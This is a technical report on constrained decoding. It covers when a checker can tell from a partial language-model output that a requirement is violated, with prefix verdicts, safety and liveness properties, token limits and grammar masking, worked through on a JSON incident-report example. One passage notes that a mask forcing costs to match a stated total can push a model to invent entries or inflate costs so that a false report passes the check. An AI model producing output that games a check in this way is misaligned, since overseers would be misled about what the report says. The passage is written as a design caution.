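# Checking language-model output during generation and after it: what a partial output can settle and what needs the whole

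## What a checker can see while a model is writing

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, computing each from all the text before it. People who build on such models usually need the text to meet some condition. For example, it may have to parse as JSON (a common data format), compile, refer only to figures that exist, or contain no instructions for making a weapon. A separate program, the checker, tests for this. It can run after every token, at the end of a sentence or section, or once on the finished text. An early check can stop a bad output before the model uses more computation on it and before a reader sees it. But an early check sees only part of the text, which often isn't enough to tell whether the finished text will meet the condition.

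### The decoding loop

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it takes the prompt and the prefix (the output written so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A decoding procedure then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling), and appends it to the prefix. In symbols, sampling at step *t* draws *x*ₜ from *p*(· | prompt, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁). This process never removes a token, so if a checker finds a problem ten tokens back, the surrounding program has to cut the prefix back to that point and sample again from there.

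The vocabulary includes an end-of-output token, which carries no text. When the loop draws this token, generation stops, and the text written so far is the complete output. The model therefore assigns a probability to stopping at every step, as it does to any other token. Operators also set a token limit, which caps the number of steps. If the loop reaches the limit before drawing an end-of-output token, the text is still only a prefix, such as a JSON object missing its last brace.

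A checker can run inside the generation loop, after the model computes probabilities for the next token and before one is drawn. *AGDecode* (2026), which presents a system for constraining generated code, describes the usual arrangement. The checker keeps a state that summarises the prefix and tests whether appending each candidate token would leave at least one valid completion possible. The decoding procedure sets the probability of any rejected token to zero (masking), and the checker updates its state after the draw. A checker in this position can test tokens before they enter the text, whereas one outside the loop receives only tokens that have already been picked.

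Tokens are awkward units for checking partial output because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, set boundaries by frequency statistics, not by words or grammar. A single token can hold a closing quotation mark, a closing bracket and a comma, which a JSON parser reads as three symbols. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a checker permits exactly those prefixes that can still grow into a grammatical text. Because one token can hold several symbols, the proof has to reason about the whole run of grammar symbols that a candidate token emits, and it treats the end of the output as a special case. A token can also stop in the middle of a symbol, so the last symbol of a prefix is often still open. A prefix that ends in `re` may continue as `return` or as `result`, and a 1 may turn out to be the start of 10. *AGDecode* describes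 one remedy, which is to parse characters instead of tokens. The parser keeps a grammar of everything that could still follow, and if a character leaves that grammar with no possible text, that character was the error.

(Some language models do not write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in tokens at scattered positions, so their partial outputs have gaps in the middle. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) applies to such texts the same test, whether some way of filling in the rest is valid.)

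Many chat products stream their output, sending tokens to the user's screen as the model produces them, so that users don't have to wait for a long answer to finish before they start reading. A check at the very end can withhold the whole answer only if the product doesn't stream. When it does stream, the text sent before the check returns a result is the check's exposure window. The product can remove this text from the screen afterwards, but someone may have already read it. It can also hold back the latest few dozen tokens until the checker catches up, which delays the output.

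### Completable, dead and settled prefixes

A requirement sorts complete outputs into valid and invalid, so we can treat it as the set *L* of all valid complete outputs. For "the output parses as JSON", *L* is the set of texts that parse as JSON. "The answer is harmless" also defines a set, but nobody can write down its membership rule, and in practice a trained classifier stands in for it. Even for program code, the set a checker tests can differ from the set its users have in mind. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes the programs a model is likely to write, the programs people want from it, and the programs the checker accepts. For programming languages with a complex type system, the last two sets cannot match exactly, so the checker has to accept some invalid programs or reject some valid ones.

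Write *w* for a prefix and *wu* for that prefix followed by a continuation *u*, which may be empty. Then:

- *w* is **completable** if *wu* ∈ *L* for some *u*;
- *w* is **dead** if there is no such *u*;
- *w* is **settled** if *wu* ∈ *L* for every *u*.

The verdict is "violated" for a dead prefix and "satisfied" for a settled one. Any other prefix is "undetermined", because some continuations would make the output valid and others would make it invalid. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) gives these formulas for finite sequences of events, under the names "possibly good", "necessarily bad" and "necessarily good", and shows that exactly one of the three verdicts applies to any sequence. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining the output of language models, uses the "possibly good" formula but calls such a prefix "completable". Its decoding loop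 has to keep the output completable after each token.

As a simple example, suppose outputs contain only round brackets, and *L* is the set of balanced strings, in which every bracket has a partner.

| Written so far | A continuation that makes it valid | A continuation that makes it invalid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `)` | stop here | undetermined |
| `()` | stop here | `)` | undetermined |
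| `(()` | `)` | stop here | undetermined |
| `())` | none | any | violated |
| `()` and the end-of-output token | already valid | none | satisfied |
| `(()` and the end-of-output token | none | already invalid | violated |

Although the definitions cover infinitely many continuations, a program can check for balanced brackets with one counter, the number *d* of brackets opened and not yet closed. If *d* drops below zero, no continuation can balance the string, because later text cannot remove a surplus closing bracket. Otherwise, adding *d* closing brackets will balance it. No prefix can be judged satisfied before the output ends, because enough extra closing brackets would unbalance any string. A checker can report "satisfied" early for other kinds of requirement, such as "the output contains at least one `()`", which stays true once the pair appears.

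The token limit tightens the definition, since only continuations that fit within it count. If *r* tokens are left and each bracket takes one token, a prefix with *d* unclosed brackets can finish properly only if *d* + 1 ≤ *r*, because the end-of-output token also takes one. So `((((` with four tokens left is dead, although it could be completed if there were no limit.

"Completable" is also a weaker condition than it sounds, because it requires only that a valid continuation exists, however unlikely the model is to write it. A half-finished proof that has become nonsense is usually completable, since the model could write "ignore the above" on the next line and start again.

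Some undetermined prefixes, such as `()`, would be valid if the output stopped there, and others, such as `(`, would not. Researchers who monitor running systems therefore often use four verdicts, which *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) calls permanent satisfaction, current satisfaction, current violation and permanent violation. Inside the decoding loop, the checker can allow the end-of-output token under current satisfaction but not under current violation. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) repeats the objection that a "current" verdict applies only if the run stops at that point, which makes it rather arbitrary for something like a warning light that flashes forever. The objection has much less force for a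 language model, which can stop at any step.

A prefix can be dead without containing anything that looks like a mistake. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a number that must rise at every step and must at some point equal 2. After 0, 1, the requirement is currently violated, but a 2 would satisfy it. After 0, 3, no continuation can satisfy it. The number has risen at every step so far, and the rule about reaching 2 could still be met on its own, but no continuation can meet both rules. For rules with arithmetic in them, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can return the right verdict for every rule and every prefix, so a checker can't always tell that a prefix is dead.

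### Where the definitions come from

These ideas are older than language models. They come from verification, the branch of computer science that tests whether programs behave as specified. In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the demands one can make on a running program into safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. ("Safety" here has nothing to do with harmful content. A rule about commas can be a safety property.)

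*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a precise definition of liveness alongside a formal definition of safety. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can repair the violation, which the paper calls "irremediable". An example is that two processes never enter a critical section of code at the same time. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued in a way that satisfies it. An example is that every request for service eventually gets it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For balanced brackets, the safety property is never closing more brackets than have been opened, and the liveness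 property is eventually closing every bracket that was opened.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010), whose definitions were in print by 2001, defines a bad prefix as a finite sequence that no continuation can bring into the set, and a good prefix as one that every continuation keeps in the set. This report calls them dead and settled prefixes. Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so each violation of a safety property becomes unavoidable at an earliest point, the end of its minimal bad prefix. The paper is about searching a model of a system for errors before anyone runs the system, where it is much easier to look for a finite bad prefix than for an infinite run that goes wrong.

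Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, took the step from there to watching a single run as it happens. They argued that a monitor that can answer only "true" or "false" gives misleading answers, so they added "inconclusive". Take the rule that nothing may use a component before its `init` function has run. If the program uses the component too soon, the rule is false, and if `init` runs first, the rule is true, whatever comes later. Until one of these happens, the answer is "inconclusive". The monitors they construct return "true" or "false" at the shortest prefix that justifies it, so no correct monitor could do so earlier. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, that no further observation can change a "true" or "false" verdict, so a checker that has reached one can stop reading.

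### What changes when the text has an end

Most of that theory concerns endless runs, such as those of servers and controllers meant to operate indefinitely. Some requirements on such runs never get a verdict. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives the example "it is always the case that a request will eventually be answered". After any finite stretch, an open request may still be answered and a future request may never be, so a monitor for this rule would output "inconclusive" forever.

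Like the rule that every request must get an answer, the rule that every footnote marker must have a footnote stays undetermined while a language model is writing. Once the model produces the end-of-output token, the rule is satisfied if every marker has a note and violated otherwise. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that the definitions become simpler in this setting, where prefixes and continuations are both finite. Winkler and colleagues note that, in the standard logics, some formulas about infinite runs cannot be monitored, while every formula of the finite-run version can.

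Alpern and Schneider fit terminating programs into their framework by repeating the final state forever, and the end-of-output token can be repeated in the same way. Every invalid complete output then has a dead prefix, at the latest once the first end-of-output token is added to the text. Only an output that never ended could be invalid without having a dead prefix, and the token limit rules that out. Every requirement on complete outputs is therefore a safety property in the 1985 sense. The old division no longer separates what a monitor can catch from what it can never catch, and requirements differ only in how long before the end a violation becomes certain.

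Rules differ a lot in how early a checker can settle them. De Giacomo and colleagues worked out which verdicts are possible for common rules about business processes, and their results carry over to documents. "At most once", their rule for closing a purchase order, is permanently violated at the second occurrence, so a report that may have only one abstract fails as soon as a second one begins, perhaps thousands of tokens before the end. "At least once" can be satisfied early but can fail only when the text stops. "Every *a* has a later *b*", the footnote rule, can't be permanently satisfied or permanently violated until the text ends.

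## Finding the point at which a violation becomes certain

People who build on language models often say that a requirement "needs the complete output", but they can mean different things. Sometimes later text might still repair the fault. Sometimes nothing could repair it, but no program can work that out before the next token is due. Sometimes the text alone doesn't contain the answer, however much of it the model has written. Each obstacle has its own remedy, and some remedies allow a check long before the end.

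Suppose a model writes reports on computer outages as JSON, in this format:

```
{"entries": [
   {"id": "E1", "action": "restore the database", "needs": ["E2"], "cost": 400},
   {"id": "E2", "action": "replace the disk", "needs": [], "cost": 250},
   {"id": "close", "action": "close the incident", "needs": ["E1"], "cost": 0}],
 "total": 650,
 "summary": "Engineers replaced the disk (E2), restored the database (E1) and closed the incident (close)."}
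```

The format fixes the order of the fields. Costs are whole numbers of zero or more, written in plain digits, and `needs` lists the entries that had to come first. A report must meet seven requirements. It must parse as JSON. No two entries may share an identifier. The dependencies must not be circular. Every identifier under `needs` must belong to an entry in the report. Every entry except `close` must appear under the `needs` of another entry, so that the report contains no irrelevant work. The total must equal the sum of the costs, and the summary must cover every entry.

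### Three questions about a requirement

To find out how early a checker can catch a violation, ask these questions in order:

1. Can a prefix be dead before the output ends?
2. Can a program recognise a dead prefix within one decoding step, the short time the model takes to compute a token?
3. Does the verdict depend only on the text so far, or also on running code, on outside sources or on a reader?

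A requirement is **prefix-decidable** if its violations produce a dead prefix before the output ends and a program can recognise that prefix within a decoding step. It is **global** if, in general, a program can recognise violations only in the complete output. Someone who answers "no" to any of the questions may call a requirement global, but the right response depends on which question it was.

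One rule might require the summary to mention every entry by its identifier. A summary that has left out E2 so far may still mention it in its last sentence. Only the summary's closing quotation mark, the second-to-last character of the output, rules that out, so a faster computer couldn't detect the violation any earlier. A designer can block the closing quotation mark while an identifier is missing, so that the model has to keep writing, or change the format to put the summary before the entries.

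Speed is a separate problem, because a prefix can lose every valid completion long before the output ends without any practical program being able to detect it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with 3SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Suppose the output consists of a problem followed by a proposed solution. A program can easily check the complete output by going through the clauses one by one. But when the model has written only the problem, the prefix has a valid completion exactly when the problem has a solution. 3SAT is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no program can decide this for every problem in time polynomial in the problem's length.

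The same difficulty could arise with the incident report. Suppose the total came first, and the entries had to come from a fixed price list with each item used at most once. A checker would then have to solve the subset-sum problem, which is also NP-complete, to determine whether a half-written report can still reach its total exactly. If the prices are small whole numbers, a table of reachable sums gives the answer quickly, so it is worth looking for such special structure. Otherwise, a designer can run the slow test less often, say at the end of each entry, or use a fast test that misses some prefixes with no valid completion and run a full check at the end.

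Monitors for temporal rules usually compile each rule into an automaton in advance, which makes the later steps fast but can take a very long time for a large rule. Winkler and colleagues instead update the rule after each event and test whether what remains of it is satisfiable. For rules without arithmetic, this handled 18% more of their benchmark cases, because building the automaton timed out on large rules. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast.

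A fast test of whether a partial text can still meet a constraint doesn't show how likely the model is to complete it that way. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives the example of lines that must have exactly ten syllables. A simple counter shows whether a line can still end on the tenth syllable. But to produce ten-syllable lines in the same proportions as the model would if it discarded all other lines, a decoder needs the probability of ending at ten from each prefix, which means summing over all the continuations.

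The third question is whether the monitor can observe evidence of the violation. Suppose each cost has to match an invoice. The text `"cost": 400` looks the same whether the invoice amount is 400 or 4,000, so waiting for the complete output doesn't help. Bollig describes the general case, in which a monitor can observe only part of what happens. In one of his examples, an error doesn't affect anything the monitor observes, so no monitor can report it. In another, a visible signal always follows the error, and the monitor can report the error once the signal arrives, though there is no limit on how long that may take.

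A requirement that depends on something outside the text may still allow an early check if the checker has the evidence it needs. If it has the invoices before generation starts, it can reject a cost at the first wrong digit. If an entry contains a repair script that has to run without errors, a program can run the script as soon as the entry is finished. If the summary has to make sense to a manager, a person or a trained classifier has to read it.

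### Quantities that only grow

For many requirements, the answer to the first question depends on whether some quantity can decrease. A count of entries can't, so the rules "at most once" and "at least once" extend to any number. "At most five entries" fails permanently when the sixth entry begins, and "at least five entries" can fail only when the list ends.

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2023), in *Prompting Is Programming*, turned this observation into a general method. Their query language, LMQL, lets a user write constraints next to a prompt, and its runtime evaluates them after every token. It gives each intermediate value one of four labels:

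- FIN: the value is fixed;
- INC: it can only grow;
- DEC: it can only shrink;
- VAR: it may change in any way.

Text counts as growing if the model only appends to it, and a set counts as growing if it only gains members. While the model is writing a variable, the variable and its word count are both INC. When the model finishes the variable, both become FIN.

The labels then pass upwards through the constraint. If *x* < *y* is true now, the result is final when *x* can't rise and *y* can't fall. By the same reasoning, if *x* < *y* is false now, the result is final when *x* can't fall and *y* can't rise. "At most five entries" means that the count is less than six. The count is INC and six is FIN, which gives these verdicts:

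| Entries so far | "At most five" | "At least five" |
|---|---|---|
| 3, list still open | true, may change | false, may change |
| 5, list still open | true, may change | true, final |
| 6, list still open | false, final | true, final |
| 3, list closed | true, final | false, final |

"Exactly five" combines the two rules, so an excess shows early and a shortage only when the list closes.

Small details of a format can change a label. The running sum of the costs is INC because no cost is negative, so once a partial report exceeds the spending limit, it stays over. If the format allowed refunds, the sum would be VAR, and a report over the limit might come back under it. Such details also matter within an unfinished number. A cost of `40` may still become `400`, but extra digits never make a whole number smaller, so a checker can safely compare the unfinished cost with an upper limit. If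 the incident format allowed exponents, as standard JSON does, `400` could become `400e-2`, which is 4, and the checker would have to wait for the number to end.

These labels identify a violation after a token has entered the text. To mask tokens, LMQL also has to evaluate each candidate before it is added, so it derives a rule for each constraint that gives the value and label that would result from appending a given token. Suppose a variable must equal "Stephen Hawking" and the model has written "Steph". Any token that isn't a prefix of the remaining text, "en Hawking", would make the constraint permanently false, so the mask removes it.

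When LMQL's rules can't determine a token's effect, the mask still allows the token. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that the mask therefore never removes a token that could still lead to a valid output, and they call this soundness. *ChopChop* uses "sound" differently, for checkers that accept only completable prefixes, and calls checkers that accept all completable prefixes "complete". To avoid confusion, we can call it a **wrong rejection** when a check blocks a completable prefix, and a **missed violation** when it accepts a prefix that has no valid completion. LMQL's masks make no wrong rejections, but they can miss violations, and the decoder then has to backtrack.

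LMQL misses some violations because it works out the verdict on a compound constraint from the verdicts on its parts. The constraint "*a* and *b*" is false for good if either half is, but it can also be false for good when neither half is. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses the corresponding case for "or". The statement "at some point *a* holds, or at some point *a* does not hold" is certain to be true before anything has happened, although neither half is.

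The incident report would have this problem if its rule about unused entries made no exception for `close`. If every entry were needed by another, we could move from any entry to one that needs it, then to one that needs that one, and so on without end. Since the list is finite, we would eventually return to an entry we had already visited. That is a circular dependency, so no report with at least one entry could satisfy both rules, and a violation would be certain from the first entry. But a checker that evaluated the rules separately would report nothing until the model completed a circular dependency or tried to end the list with an unused entry.

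### Splitting a requirement into an early part and a remainder

"Exactly five entries" splits into "at most five", which can fail before the list ends, and "at least five", which can fail only when it ends. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so such a split always exists. Their proof constructs it by taking the smallest safety property that contains the original one and leaving the remaining requirements to the liveness property.

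The construction also works on finite texts, and *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) defines safety for them in the same way. If the end-of-output token counts as part of the text, every requirement becomes a safety property, so separating safety properties from other requirements is useful only when that token is excluded.

As before, let *L* be the set of valid outputs. Let *C* be the set of completable texts and *D* the set of dead ones. Every text belongs to either *C* or *D*, so

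*L* = *C* ∩ (*L* ∪ *D*).

The set *C* is the early part, and a text that leaves it can never return. The set *L* ∪ *D* is the remainder, which excludes only texts that are completable but not yet valid. No prefix can violate the remainder for good, because a completable text can always grow into a valid one and a dead text is already in the set. Including dead texts in the remainder does no harm, because *C* already excludes them.

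In a decoding loop, a checker can enforce the early part of a requirement by masking ordinary tokens that would make the text impossible to complete correctly. It can enforce the remainder by masking the end-of-output token while the output is unfinished. For "exactly five entries", in a format that ends with the list, the checker would block a sixth entry and would not let the list end before the fifth was complete.

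Alpern and Schneider give the example of a requirement that events of one type happen until an event of a second type does. The part that can be violated partway through is that nothing else happens before the second type of event. The other part is that this event does happen. They similarly split a program's correctness into "if the program stops, its result is right" and "the program stops".

Not every split is useful, though. The same paper proves that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states. An artificial example for text is "the output is valid or ends in a comma" and "the output is valid or ends in a full stop". An output that satisfies both must be valid, since it can't end in both characters. But later text can always add a comma or a full stop, so neither rule on its own can fail for good before the end. A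 checker that monitored the two separately would never stop an output early, even if the original requirement failed at the first wrong character. The theorem also gives no fast way to compute *C*. In the 3SAT example, testing membership of *C* is the hard problem itself.

### The incident report, rule by rule

With entries first, then the total, then the summary, and no token limit, these are the earliest points at which each violation becomes certain:

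| Requirement | Violation certain at | Why not earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | the first character that leaves no grammatical continuation | the grammar still allows a valid ending |
| No duplicate identifier | the closing quotation mark of the second copy | `E1` may still become `E12` |
| No circular dependency | the closing quotation mark of the reference that completes the circle | the reference may still name another entry |
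| No reference to a missing entry | the bracket that closes the list of entries | a later entry may have that identifier |
| No unused entry | the bracket that closes the list of entries | a later entry may need it |
| Total equals the sum of the costs | the first digit that departs from the sum, or the end of the number if it is too short | the digits so far still match |
| Summary covers every entry, meaning that it names each identifier | the closing quotation mark of the summary | the next sentence may name it |
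| Summary covers every entry, meaning that it explains each action | when a reader or a trained classifier judges the finished summary | the text alone doesn't settle it |

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* proves that, for JSON syntax, a mask can act exactly at the point given in the table. The last requirement needs two rows because "covers" can mean naming the identifiers, which a program can check by searching the text, or explaining the actions, which a reader has to judge. The wording "the summary must be complete" doesn't specify which check to build.

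### References to entries that don't exist yet

Four rows of the table concern identifiers. Two of the violations become certain immediately and the other two only when the list closes, though people often treat all four rows as one requirement, "the cross-references must be consistent".

A checker can handle them all by keeping two sets that only grow: the identifiers that entries have defined (*D*ₑ) and the identifiers that appear under `needs` (*N*). A duplicate is a second attempt to add the same identifier to *D*ₑ, and nothing later undoes it. Dependencies also only accumulate, so a completed circle stays. But the missing entries are the members of *N* that are not in *D*ₑ, and the unused entries are the members of *D*ₑ that are not in *N* (leaving aside `close`). The difference between two growing sets can shrink as well as grow, which makes it VAR in LMQL's terms.

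In the sample report, the model writes E1 first and lists E2 as a dependency. E2 is then in *N* but not in *D*ₑ. This forward reference creates a **pending obligation**, something that later text must supply, and the definition of E2 fulfills it. E1 is unused until the `close` entry names it. When the model tries to close the list, both differences are empty, so the checker allows the closing bracket. A checker that treated every undefined identifier as an error would reject this valid report at its first dependency.

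The checker has to track a pending obligation, even though it isn't a violation, because it limits where the text may stop. Usually the limit applies well before the end of the output. In the incident report, the checker has to block the bracket that closes the list until the obligation is met, since neither the total nor the summary can define an entry. If it blocked only the end-of-output token, the decoder would reach a point where it could neither stop nor repair the report. Winkler and colleagues use a similar idea for temporal rules in general. After each event, their procedure rewrites the rule into the "remaining obligation", which is what the rest of the run has to satisfy. If nothing could satisfy it, the violation is permanent.

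Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, built a checker for models that turn an English sentence into a graph of its meaning. The model writes the graph as text in which concepts refer to one another by relative position, so `-2` means the concept two places back and `+1` means the next one. The checker immediately rejects a backward reference that points to a place before the beginning, and it rejects a circular link as soon as the model writes it. It stores a forward reference as a pending target and blocks the end-of-output token until the model writes the target. It waits until the end to test whether all the parts of the graph connect.

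Zhang also counted which fault came first when models wrote without any constraint. A model trained on only 600 examples produced 267 invalid graphs out of 1,132. The first fault was a spelling or syntax error in 116 of them, an unresolved forward reference in 46, a cycle in 45 and an out-of-range reference in 39. Unresolved forward references and missing parts of the graph, which showed up only when the model tried to stop, together accounted for 56 of the 267 failures, about a fifth. A model trained on all 9,057 examples produced 35 invalid graphs, and 13 of those, more than a third, had an unresolved forward reference. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a larger share of better models' mistakes show up late. On a separate test set, the typical first failure moved from 71% of the way through the output to 89%.

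### How the order of the fields moves the point

The table depends on the order in which the model writes the entries. Suppose the format required every entry to come after the entries it needs, so that E2 had to come before E1. A reference to a missing entry would then be certain at the first character that ruled out every identifier already written. The only possible circle would be an entry that named itself. Whether an entry was unused would remain uncertain until the list closed, because a later entry might need it.

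The opposite order also makes only one of the two violations certain early. `close` would come first, and every other entry would have to come after an entry that needs it. A checker could then be certain that an entry was unused as soon as its identifier was complete, but it could not be certain that an entry was missing until the list ended.

The same is true of the summary. If it came first, an entry it didn't name would be a violation as soon as the entry's identifier was complete. But every identifier in the summary would then become a pending obligation, and the model would have to summarise work it hadn't yet described.

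Moving the total also changes when the checker can catch a mismatch. When the total comes last, the checker already has every cost. In the sample report the sum is 650, so the first digit must be 6, and the mask can remove the other digits before the model writes any of them. The surrounding program could also add up the costs and fill in the total itself. When the total comes first, the model writes it before the costs. If the costs exceed the total, the violation is certain at the digit that takes the running sum over it. If they fall short, the violation is certain only when the list closes, since one more entry could make up the difference.

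Putting the total first can therefore make a violation certain earlier in the document, but that is a poor reason to do it, because the distance between the mistake and the point of certainty matters more than where that point falls. A wrong total at the start may not show until the model has written hundreds of tokens of entries, and the decoder would have to discard them all to correct it. If the total comes last, the mask blocks a wrong total before it is written, so no tokens have to be discarded.

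Enforcing the rule when the total comes first also has a worse effect. If a mask prevents the list from closing until the costs reach the stated total, the model has to make up any shortfall by inventing an entry or inflating a cost, and the resulting report passes the check even though it is false.

### How a token limit moves the point

With a token limit, some requirements that could otherwise be met later are certain to be violated once too few tokens remain to meet them. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, made the same observation about real-time systems. Requiring a response eventually is a classic liveness property, but requiring it within a fixed time has much in common with a safety property.

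To apply this to generated text, let *d*(*w*) be the fewest further tokens, including the end-of-output token, that would turn the prefix *w* into a valid complete output. Zhang calls this the distance to acceptance. If a length limit leaves *r* tokens, *w* is dead when *d*(*w*) > *r*. Without a limit, it is dead only when *d*(*w*) is infinite.

Suppose the shortest possible entry takes 15 tokens, and closing the list, adding the total and a minimal summary, and stopping take another 26. If the list is still open and the report refers to *k* different missing entries, it needs at least 15*k* + 26 more tokens. With 80 tokens left, there is room for three missing entries, which need 71 tokens, but not for four, which need 86. If the model refers to a fourth missing entry at this point, the report can no longer be validly completed within the limit, even though every character so far is correct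 and a later entry could have resolved the reference if there were no limit.

Many decoders don't track this distance. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) lists seven systems that mask tokens by grammar, including Outlines and XGrammar, none of which accounts for how many tokens remain. Such a system can ensure that every prefix could be completed and still return a broken output when the limit cuts it off. The paper's own decoder estimates the distance from each parser state. The estimate may be too high but never too low, so the decoder may reject a prefix that could just have finished, but it never lets the output reach the limit before it is complete.

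Zhang measured the effect with a limit of 68 tokens, enough for 90% of the reference outputs in the test set. A mask that ignored the limit left 74 of 1,132 graphs cut off. Stopping the model 16 tokens early and adding an automatic ending completed nearly all the graphs, but put made-up placeholders into 162 of them. The method that worked best produced valid graphs in all 1,132 cases. It keeps a valid ending in reserve at every step, and accepts a token the model prefers only if a program can find a valid ending from there that fits the limit. If it finds no such token, it writes the next token of the ending it already has.

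A fixed margin can be enough when little remains to be completed. In a second graph format that Zhang tested, closing a cut-off text took at most eight tokens, mostly for closing brackets, and a margin of eight made every output valid. In the first format it took up to 40, because unresolved references need whole new concepts. The incident report is more like the first format, since a missing entry takes far more tokens to add than a missing bracket.

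For simpler requirements, a decoder can compute the distance exactly. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) does this for requirements that a finite automaton can express, and masks every token that can't lead to a valid output within the limit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that this kind of mask is the least restrictive one that still guarantees a valid output. For the JSON formats tested in that paper, the limit changed the mask only in the last 17 to 38 tokens before the limit, so outputs that ended earlier were unaffected. If even the shortest valid output is longer than the limit, the decoder can report before the model writes anything that no valid output is possible.

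## Checking syntax at every token

Valid JSON is the easiest of the incident report's seven requirements to enforce early, because a program can determine after every token whether the text can still become valid. The difficulty is doing this fast enough, since a modern vocabulary has 100,000 tokens or more and the program must check all of them in the few milliseconds the model takes to compute their probabilities.

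### Regular expressions

A regular expression can describe simple formats, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list. For example, `(foo)+d` describes one or more copies of `foo` followed by `d`. A program can compile any regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each character. The text matches if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

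Before using an automaton for masking, the program removes every state that cannot reach an accepting state. After that, any partial text the automaton has not rejected can be completed into a valid one.

Skipping this step can leave the model stuck. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an engine for writing database queries that limited column names to those in the database and also required them to fit a pattern without parentheses. One database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`. The engine let the model start writing this name because each letter matched an entry on the list, but the pattern ruled out the parenthesis, so the mask ended up with no permitted tokens. The engine now compares the names with the pattern before generation starts.

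Automata read characters, but the model writes tokens. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, bridge the gap with a second machine, a transducer, which reads tokens and outputs their characters. Feeding its output into the first automaton, and merging the two, gives a single automaton that reads tokens. Their example vocabulary has five tokens: `f`, `oo`, `foo`, `for` and `food`. For `(foo)+d`, the merged automaton permits these:

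| Written so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `f`, `foo`, `food` |
| `f` | `oo` |
| `foo` | `f`, `foo`, `food` |
| `food` | end of output |

At each step, the decoder looks up which tokens the current state permits, masks the rest, samples a permitted token and moves to the state it leads to. The token `for` is never permitted. If the vocabulary lacked `food`, the other four tokens could never produce the final `d`, and every prefix would be a dead end. The program therefore has to remove dead-end states after merging the two machines, even if it has already removed them from the character automaton.

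Some useful constraints are awkward to write as regular expressions but have small automata. One requires the model to copy a passage word for word from a given text. A regular expression for "any substring of this text" grows with the square of the text's length, while the automaton grows in proportion to the length. Koo and colleagues added a shorthand for this constraint, which a designer could use to stop a model from inventing quotations.

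### Brackets and the stack

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to any depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open brackets. JSON and programming languages allow such nesting, so their syntax needs a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* uses a small grammar for sums with parentheses, which we can write like this:

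```
sum   → value  or  value + sum
value → number  or  ( sum )
```

A parser for this grammar needs two states, one for when a value must come next and one for when it has just read a value. It also needs a stack, a list that it changes only at the top. An opening bracket adds an entry and a closing bracket removes one. If the stack is empty, a closing bracket is an error.

| Written so far | Open brackets | `+` | `)` | `(` | End of output |
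|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 0 | allowed | masked | masked | allowed |
| `(1` | 1 | allowed | allowed | masked | masked |
| `(1+` | 1 | masked | masked | allowed | masked |
| `(1)` | 0 | allowed | masked | masked | allowed |

The first two rows differ only in the stack. The checker masks a closing bracket after `1`, where it would have no partner, but allows it after `(1`, where it would complete the pair. A counter would be enough for this grammar, as it was for the balanced brackets earlier, but JSON has both square and curly brackets, so the checker has to record which kind must be closed first.

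### Tokens that don't line up with grammar symbols

Most parsers don't read characters directly. A lexer first groups the characters into grammar symbols, such as a number or a plus sign. It usually takes the longest match, so it reads `12` as one number rather than two. After `1`, it therefore passes nothing to the parser until it sees the next character. The model's next token might be `2`, which extends the number, or `)+`, which ends it and adds two more symbols.

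The simplest method is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, but this is too slow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) timed a version of the tool Outlines that did this for programming languages. It took about 13 to 15 seconds per token with vocabularies of 128,000 tokens or more.

Their own tool, GreatGramma, does most of the work before generation. For each state of the lexer and each token, it records the symbols that the token would complete, followed by one further symbol that the lexer could produce next. If the lexer is in the middle of a number, the entries for the small grammar include these:

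| Token | Symbols it completes | Sequence for the parser to test |
|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2` or `12` | none | number |
| `+` or `1+` | number | number, `+` |
| `(` | number | number, `(` |
| `)` | number | number, `)` |
| `)+` | number, `)` | number, `)`, `+` |

Many tokens share a sequence, so the parser can test the sequence once, and a reversed copy of the table then gives all the tokens that sequence permits.

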